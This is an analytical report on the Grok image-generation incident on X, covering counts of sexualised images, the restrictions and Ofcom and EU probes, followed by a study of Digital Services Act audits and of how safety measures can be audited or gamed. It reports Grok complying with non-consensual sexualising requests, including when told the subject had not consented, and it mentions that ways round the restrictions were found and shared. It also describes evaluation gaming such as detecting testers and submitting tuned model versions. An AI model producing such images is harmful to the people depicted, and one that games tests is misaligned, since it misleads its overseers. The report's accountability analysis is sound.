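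On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's account on X posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Users typically replied to somebody's photograph and told Grok what to change, and Grok posted the result publicly.

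On 8 January (9 January in some reports), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Neither restriction covered Grok's own website or app.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom (2026), one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had not issued provisional findings and planned another update before the end of the year.

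The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions in the EU. X was still under investigation in early December 2026, when the EU's ban on intimate-image generators took effect.

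### What the researchers counted

Four groups published detailed measurements in January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, and Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated totals. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for AI Forensics, described a set of images. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, looked at users' requests.

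| | Material | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | Realistic images of people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% sexualised; 0.5% sexualised and likely to show children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
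| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, not a random sample | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| CIR | 1,625 requests, found by keyword | One hour on 7 January | Requests for abusive edits | 72% concerned women; 98% of those were sexualised |

The most widely repeated figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an extrapolation from 101 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. The Center found 101 such images in its sample and scaled up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, so each image in the sample represents about 231. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

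Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center used an OpenAI model to classify the images and that people checked every image of a child by hand. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find children the model missed, so it probably makes the figure too low. The Center counted about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children separately.

The total of 3 million sexualised images is uncertain mainly because of classifier error. Sampling error is only about 30,000 either way, but the classifier had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that were flagged. That score is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million, depending on whether wrongly flagged or missed images were more common.

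The definition of a sexualized image matters even more, because it would include Musk's own bikini picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the requests, so it couldn't separate edits of real photographs from images of invented people, or establish who had consented.

Others have dropped these qualifications. An AI-written summary in an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the Center's estimate could be too high or too low, and a picture of a child in swimwear is not necessarily illegal.

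Bouchaud's figures for children are much lower than the Center's once the definitions match. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing somebody who looked 18 or younger. That count includes ordinary pictures, and 18-year-olds are adults. Bouchaud looked through them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Scaling up those 30 images the way the Center scaled its figure would give about 7,000.

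The gap between 30 and 101 in two sets of 20,000 is too large to be due to chance. But both figures could be correct, because the two periods share only four days, Bouchaud's images were not a random sample, and the Center also counted boys and sexual poses.

Hourly rates vary even more. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour, on 31 December. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour on 5 and 6 January. The Center's total works out at about 11,400 an hour. Copyleaks observed only part of the stream, on the day interest took off, and counted only images that seemed non-consensual.

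### Why none of these is a violation rate

Calculating a violation rate requires counting refused requests as well as fulfilled ones, and a refused request produces no image to sample. Bouchaud notes that Grok complied with all of a series of abusive requests under one teenager's post, but found those requests by starting from finished images, so refusals could not have appeared among them.

CIR has the opposite problem, because it collected requests but not Grok's answers. It also searched by keyword, so its 98% is not a share of all requests to Grok. Its most useful finding is that more than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade somebody. A simple block on those phrases would have stopped many of these requests, at least until users reworded them.

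Samples of public posts also miss posts that have disappeared. On 15 January, 29% of the Center's 101 sampled images of children were still accessible on X, so a researcher who began collecting that day might have concluded that the problem was less than a third as large. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of Grok's conversations on X, similarly warns that its rate of toxic replies is a lower bound.

Other images never appeared on X, so no sample of X posts would have included them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts found criminal images of children on a dark web forum, where users said Grok had made them. The images prove that the harm occurred, but the link to Grok rests on the users' word.

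### What Grok would make and what X made public

Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that besides choosing training data and adding filters, a developer can write standing instructions for a model and rewrite users' requests before the model receives them. Grok's published instructions said that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. Salvaggio suspects that this line made the model more permissive. xAI could test this by sending Grok the same requests with and without the line.

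Grok also labelled some images as unsuitable for work, and users had to click to see them. Salvaggio points out that the detector behind these labels could have stopped Grok from posting the images. xAI had a working, if imperfect, safeguard and chose a weak response for when it triggered.

Publishing the pictures automatically was a separate design choice. AI Forensics notes that Grok's pictures on X were public by default, whereas users of a standalone chatbot decide whether to share. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. These figures show that people routinely brought Grok into somebody else's conversation, where a woman's altered photograph could appear directly beneath the original. They don't measure non-consensual editing, because they cover questions as well as image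 requests.

AI Forensics found that Grok's own website produced far more explicit material, including full nudity, than the Grok account on X, but users could make it in private. None of the four groups measured views, so their figures don't show how many people saw an average picture.

UK law treats these two parts of the design differently. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images because of a gap in how the Online Safety Act covers private chatbots.

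### Checks after the restrictions

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% of the images from Grok's X account showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The cause of the fall is uncertain because the new measurement came just before or during X's second restriction, which was announced on 14 or 15 January.

The paywall also changed who was making requests. Verified users made 22% of the images before it and nearly all of them afterwards. Grok may have refused more requests, or the remaining users may have asked for different things. Sending a fixed set of requests before and after each restriction would have distinguished between these explanations.

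Other checks looked for gaps:

- On 9 January, after the paywall but before the second restriction, CIR's analysts needed 15 minutes to find two ways of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.
- Conger and colleagues found later in January that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.
- Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented, according to The News International.

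The Reuters result is especially informative because it rules out the possibility that Grok had misread the situation. But without the number of attempts, it shows only that such requests could succeed.

In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and an elected American official. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. The site was still hosting such images five months after X's promises, but the finding does not show how many of them had been made since January or how often a new request would have worked.

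### What each measure would have shown, and when

| | Before late December | First week of January | After the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | A few reported cases | Thousands to millions of images, depending on the definition | Far fewer images on X; dozens found on Grok's site |
| Sampled share of images | Measurable once people were using the feature | Roughly half to two thirds | Under 10% on X; unknown for private use |
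| User survey | Little, since most targets would not have known | How many people had found altered pictures of themselves | Whether people still found them, or had stopped posting photographs |
| X's risk assessments | No assessment of Grok | The same | AI images mostly treated as made elsewhere |
| Test requests | Whether a plain request worked | The same answer, unless xAI had changed the system | Different answers on X and on Grok's site |

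Only the test requests could have given a clear warning before anybody was harmed, and a small test would probably have been enough. If Grok complied with one plain request in ten, 29 independent attempts would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one violation. xAI could have used photographs of consenting adult employees, which would have avoided the legal problems of testing for images of children. It had reason to run the test because 404 Media had described the behaviour seven months earlier.

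A test would not have predicted the scale. The number of images rose about 14-fold after Musk's post, apparently mainly because many more people tried the feature. A provider that knew its violation rate in November would still have needed to consider what would happen if the feature suddenly became popular. That possibility was not hard to foresee, because public replies showed the feature to everyone who scrolled past.

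### The assessments that left Grok out

Vergnolle examined X's three published risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a potential risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but judged that its controls were managing the risk, and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

AI Forensics found that X's 2025 report acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. X's safeguards included comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. That method works well when people share old files, but a picture that Grok has just made is not in any database. An assessment that covered Grok would have had to address this gap, whereas one that covered only uploads could rate the same safeguard as strong.

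The omission is therefore a problem of scope that a more careful score for uploads would not have solved. Vergnolle argues that Grok on X is either part of X's own service or a "related system", so Article 34 required X to assess it. That seems right for an account that posts publicly on the platform, though the Commission has not yet ruled. According to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, the Commission will also check whether X carried out and submitted a specific assessment before the rollout.

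Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team's small size helps explain why safeguards might be missing, but an outside test of Grok's answers wouldn't reveal it.

X goes slightly further in its 2026 report. Scott and Jahangir found that X accepts that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere. Those images are a problem too. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that non-consensual AI images on X go well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into them. Still, it is odd that X focuses on other companies' generators after its own, Grok, had posted millions of images in nine days.

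SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has been more specific with investors. According to Clubic, it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing. The cost to the company may be very different from the harm to the people in the pictures, but the estimate shows that SpaceX regarded Grok as a substantial source of risk.

### The companies' position

xAI first answered press questions with the claim that "legacy media lies". Musk and X's safety team then said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate. X has also said that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and it presents its January restrictions as part of that commitment.

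Holding users responsible is reasonable but not sufficient. The UK made it a crime, from 6 February 2026, to create or request a non-consensual intimate image. CIR found that some prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse it saw, so banning them would have helped. But Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, so a few bans would not have been enough. AI Forensics adds that users got their results with simple, direct requests, without having to defeat any safeguards.

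### What one case cannot prove

Grok became a case study because it went badly wrong, so it can't show how often poor risk assessments lead to harm. Other platforms may have left a generator out of their reports without similar harm following. X also might not have added safeguards even if it had assessed Grok properly, since a company can identify a risk and accept it.

The case also can't show which part of the design mattered most, because Musk's post, easy editing, weak refusals and automatic publication all coincided. CIR argues that basic safeguards work, because people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image generator "far less visibly". But those tools don't normally post their pictures in public, so abuse would be less visible even if they complied just as often. Sending all three the same requests, with photographs of consenting adults, would show whether Grok complied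 more often than the others or whether its output was mainly more visible.

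## What auditors and regulators can check

Outsiders could measure what Grok was doing because it posted its images publicly. Most evidence about a system's design, such as the results of a company's own experiments, stays inside the company. In the EU, outside auditors examine some of it every year, and regulators and approved researchers have separate rights to see it.

### How an EU audit works

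Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the provider of a very large service to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers almost all of the provider's duties under the Act, from telling users why it removed a post to reducing systemic risk. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). An audit has six main steps:

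1. The provider chooses an audit firm and checks that it is independent and has the right expertise.
2. The provider hands over its data, a description of its internal controls (the checks it runs on itself) and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
3. The auditor estimates how likely it is to reach a wrong conclusion on each duty, and plans its work accordingly.
4. The auditor examines documents, records and systems. If it uses a sample, it must choose the sample without the provider's interference, make it representative and justify its size.
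5. The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative makes the overall opinion negative.
6. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the provider has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it.

The auditor must reach each conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. The regulation doesn't define this level as a percentage.

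The provider's benchmarks matter a great deal because the auditor bases its own criteria on them. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can still conclude that the provider complied, and put the objection in the comments. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which compares four audits from 2024, gives a good example. The Act bans platforms from showing profile-based advertising to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took this to depend on the age users had stated. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old would therefore count as an adult, and the audit would find nothing wrong with the advertisements she saw. Meta's benchmark has some legal support, since the Act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to work out who is a minor. But an audit on this basis can't show how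 many children see profile-based advertisements.

Under the rules, an auditor must always test the provider's internal controls, but must test the service itself for compliance only if it has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. It may collect data from the live service, use simulated environments and try to make the system misbehave, so it could run test accounts or send a chatbot harmful requests. Solarova and colleagues found little technical testing of this kind. YouTube's auditors said they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure.

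A simple test can reveal mistakes that are not visible in documents. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never left a comment. An auditor who relied on those explanations would have repeated the error.

Audits are also slow. A new service's first audit covers a period that starts when its duties take effect, and the auditor must finish within a year of that date. ChatGPT's first audit may therefore not be due until around the start of 2028, and the public could wait another three months to read it. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the audited models several times.

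### How auditors decide how much to check

*Audit risk* is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. The regulation tells auditors to consider three parts of it. *Inherent risk* is the chance that a service like this one breaks the duty, *control risk* is the chance that the provider's own checks miss the problem, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The regulation doesn't say how to combine them, but financial auditors traditionally multiply:

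audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose a platform must tell people what it decided about the posts they reported. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor can then tolerate a detection risk of 25%, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform's checks are poor and the control risk is 80%, the detection risk must fall to 12.5%.

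Auditors reduce detection risk by looking at more records. If the platform fails to notify people in 5% of cases, a random sample of 28 records has at least a 75% chance of including one such failure, and a sample of 41 has at least an 87.5% chance. If the failure affects only one case in 1,000, an 87.5% chance requires about 2,080 records. Samples of a few dozen can therefore reveal routine failures but are almost useless for detecting rare harms.

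The inputs are also much harder to estimate for systemic risk. An auditor may have seen many companies send late notifications, but nobody has comparable data on how often a recommender system damages teenagers' health without the company noticing.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of these services itself, so it is not a neutral observer, but its figures are the most detailed available:

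| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

In 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about every service except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 services received a negative opinion overall. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The overall opinions are little help in judging how safe a service is, because one failure to send notifications on time can lead to the same opinion as a dozen serious breaches.

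The percentages in the table cover only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion, so the results look better when an auditor abstains instead of reaching a negative conclusion. Abstentions are common where they matter most. In 2025, auditors reached no conclusion for 17% of services on whether their measures against systemic risk were adequate.

Auditors often give no conclusion on matters the Commission is investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. These concerns are understandable, but they leave the public without an audit conclusion about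 the services that worry the Commission most.

Auditors were much more confident about paperwork than about design. In 2025, 87% of their conclusions were positive on whether services had kept the documents behind their risk assessments, compared with 30% on whether services had reduced the risks properly. Auditors were harshest on a routine duty, telling people promptly about decisions and how to challenge them, where 43% of conclusions were negative. One auditor gave a negative conclusion on manipulative design, partly because of infinite scroll.

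Auditors reached no negative conclusions in 2025 on the two articles about recommender systems. Those articles require platforms to explain their ranking and offer an option without profiling. TikTok could comply with both and still lead users into rabbit holes, so these results don't contradict the Commission's findings about its feed.

Even a simple tally of conclusions can mislead. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 and the highest share of any service in 2025. But its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every obligation in the article, so a negative conclusion on an article with six obligations counts six times.

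Stripchat's fully positive audit also looks less impressive in hindsight. On 26 March 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had failed to protect minors (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The auditor may have missed a serious problem, but it also used a different standard from the Commission. The Commission applied guidelines from July 2025 (SCL, 2026, *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*), which KPMG expected auditors to adopt only from the following round.

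Companies were still publishing the 2026 audits in early December. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument. An auditor can reach a firm conclusion about a safeguard during a Commission investigation, but it can't force the company to change anything.

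### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it dislikes. In 2024, X's auditor, FTI, was the only one to give negative conclusions on how a service had assessed and reduced systemic risks. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender system, moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

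Albert takes the switch as a sign of *audit capture*, in which auditors come to serve the companies they examine. The circumstances are suspicious, although X may have had other reasons. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second.

Defenders can reply that companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts. Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the result, stops an audit firm from selling the company related services for a year before or after the audit, and prevents it from auditing the same service for more than ten years in a row. Public funding would avoid the conflict of interest, but taxpayers would then pay to check some of the world's richest companies. Of the auditors' 23 opinions, 19 were negative, which would be unlikely if they wanted only to please their clients.

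The weakness in this reply is that auditors were stricter about notifications than about systemic risk. They may have been lenient with their clients where judgement was involved, or they may have had firmer evidence on notifications. The results don't show which explanation is right. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and state-funded auditors as alternatives. A regulator could also choose the auditor and bill the company, which would remove the threat of dismissal without costing the public much.

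### Other ways to get evidence

Regulators and researchers don't have to rely on audits:

| Route | What it can reach | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commission information requests | Internal documents, data and explanations | Frequent |
| Commission access to systems and premises | Databases, algorithms and offices | Access to X's technical interfaces; apparently no announced on-site inspection under the Act |
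| Researcher access under Article 40 | Public data, and internal data for vetted researchers | Public data, with many disputes; apparently few results from internal data |
| Ofcom information notices | Documents, data and live tests of a system | Frequent |
| Ofcom skilled-person reports | An expert's examination of a service | Apparently none announced |
| AI Office evaluations | General-purpose AI models | Apparently none announced |

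KPMG counted 58 Commission information requests by January 2026, of which 15 led to investigations. Three investigations had ended by then, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine for X. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer to a request. Requests can reveal whatever a company has measured, but they are less useful if the company never measured the harm. In January 2025, the Commission therefore also asked X for access to some of its technical interfaces so that officials could study moderation and the spread of posts directly.

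Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, observed that the Commission's early findings against X concerned matters it could verify objectively, such as advertising transparency, and not the quality of X's risk assessments. The 2026 fines for Temu and AliExpress suggest the Commission has since become more willing to judge platforms' risk assessments.

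Under Article 40, researchers can ask platforms for public data. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data on systemic risks, which could include exposure rates or the results of a company's experiments. Even public data has been hard to get. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have used burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Researcher access was also part of the case that led to X's fine. No auditor reached a negative conclusion on Article 40 in 2025, but this is weak evidence of compliance because, as KPMG notes, auditors did limited testing and investigations hindered their work.

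Ofcom's information notices can require a company to run a test of its system while officials watch remotely. Ofcom has used notices to collect risk assessments and data, and in October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests. A *skilled-person report* comes from an outside expert whom Ofcom appoints or approves, and the company pays for it. This arrangement resembles the alternative to company-chosen auditors described above. It would be a good way to check, for example, whether X's faster decisions about reported posts are also accurate.

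The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can use the model through an interface or examine its source code. Because the power applies to the model, an evaluation may not cover the filters and public posting that mattered so much in the Grok case.

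### When a test is itself a crime

Making an indecent image of a child is an offence in the UK, and this includes generating one with AI. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such an image has therefore made illegal material. This happens more often when a system's safeguards are weaker, so the law has discouraged testing of the systems that need it most.

Developers can test indirectly by checking whether a model can draw nude adults and, separately, children in ordinary scenes, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. They can also disconnect the generator and send requests only to the filter. Neither method measures the violation rate of the complete system.

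In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that allows ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test under strict conditions whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Previously, the foundation's analysts could study AI-generated abuse images only after offenders had made them. Authorised testers can test a model before its release, and could publish how many attempts they made and how many succeeded without publishing the images.

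The change permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results can still choose not to test. Researchers without authorisation still can't repeat the tests.

### What makes a measure auditable

The problems with audits and company figures suggest six requirements for a measure that somebody else can check:

- A fixed definition. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors had examined eight platforms' rules for labelling influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors had understood the duty in different ways.
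- A known denominator. TikTok's 75.7 million labelled AI videos mean little without the number that needed a label.
- Access to raw data. An auditor who sees only a company's summary can check the arithmetic but not whether the company counted the right things.
- Repeatability by an outsider. TikTok's 2024 auditors could not establish whether users' settings had changed their recommendations throughout the audited period, because they lacked evidence on all the changes to the algorithm.
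- A threshold set in advance. Sullivan quotes Wikipedia's 2024 auditor as saying that problems with its risk measures "may have been substantial enough to turn the audit conclusion to negative" if audit practice had been settled. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, propose explicit thresholds for each category of risk.
- Resistance to gaming. The company should not be able to improve the figure without reducing the harm.

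The table below applies these requirements to the usual form of each measure. "With access" means auditors and regulators can demand the data but the public can't see it. A safeguard test checks whether one particular protection works, such as a block on adults messaging teenagers.

| Measure | Fixed definition | Known denominator | Raw data | Outsider can repeat it | Threshold set in advance | Hard to game |
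|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Partly | No | With access | Rarely | No | No |
| Response time | Yes | Yes | With access | Partly | Sometimes | No |
| Exposure rate | Partly | Yes | With access | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Independent survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Amplification ratio | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Violation rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same version | Sometimes | Partly |
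| Safeguard test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Risk score | No | No | With access | No | No | No |

Safeguard tests are the easiest to audit because the pass threshold is obvious. A block on messages from strangers, for example, should work every time. But each test covers only one protection. Response times are also fairly easy to audit, although X could meet its targets by making fast, bad decisions. A regulator that used only the most auditable measures would learn little about bullying or compulsive use.

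### One row worked in full

Suppose a regulator wants to check the violation rate of an image generator that people might use to undress strangers.

The tester first defines a violation as a realistic image that shows the intimate parts of the person in the uploaded photograph. The tester then sends the system 3,000 requests, half plain and half reworded, using photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. Two reviewers label every image separately, and a third settles disagreements. The violation rate is the share of all 3,000 requests, including refused ones, that produce a violation. The tester saves every request, answer and label, along with the date and the version of the system.

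Before the test, the regulator decides that the generator passes if the tester can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 0.5%. The 0.5% limit is illustrative and not set by any law. With 3,000 requests, the generator can produce no more than eight violations. If it produces six, the measured rate is 0.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.4%, so it passes.

The size of the test affects the provider too. A generator with a true rate of 0.2% would fail by chance about 15% of the time. With 10,000 requests and the same threshold, it would almost never fail.

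A second laboratory can then send 3,000 new requests of the same kind. If the true rate is 0.2%, it should usually find between 2 and 11 violations. Finding 25 would suggest that the requests, the reviewers or the generator had changed, and the saved data would help show which.

The tester keeps the requests secret and uses ordinary customer accounts to make the test harder to game. It also sends lawful requests, such as requests for medical illustrations, to check that the provider hasn't blocked everything involving a human body. The result applies only to single requests of these kinds, so the regulator would need a separate test for users who keep trying.

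### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually say more simply that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

An exposure rate can fall even when users see as much violating material as before. Suppose users of a video app see a million violating videos among a billion views, a rate of 0.1%. The company then introduces autoplay, which adds a billion harmless views. The rate falls to 0.05%, although users still see a million violating videos. A regulator that rewarded low exposure rates could therefore reward a feature it considers addictive. If the company also published the number of violating views per user, the regulator could see that this number had not fallen.

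Companies can also behave differently during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during those tests. An AI company could use stricter filters for accounts it recognises as belonging to testers, or submit a version it never releases. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 ranked near the top of a popular chatbot leaderboard, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation instead of the one it released to the public. Testing through ordinary accounts, at times the company doesn't know about, makes both tactics harder.

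A secret test set, such as AILuminate's, makes it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test, but outsiders can't check whether its requests are any good. A test organisation can reduce this problem by replacing a fifth of the requests each year and publishing the old ones. It can then compare a system's results on the published and secret requests. If the system fails on 0.2% of the published requests and 1% of equally difficult secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones.

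Regulators can also rotate what they measure. A company that doesn't know which of 20 harms Ofcom will test next quarter has a reason to work on all of them. But rotation interrupts the data needed to track trends, so regulators would do well to keep a few measures constant and change the rest.

A cheaper remedy is to pair each target with a measure of what a company might sacrifice to meet it. Ofcom could look at X's response times together with a recheck of 500 randomly chosen decisions. If X got 10% of those wrong, its true error rate would probably be between 7% and 13%, which is precise enough to show whether it was responding faster by being careless.
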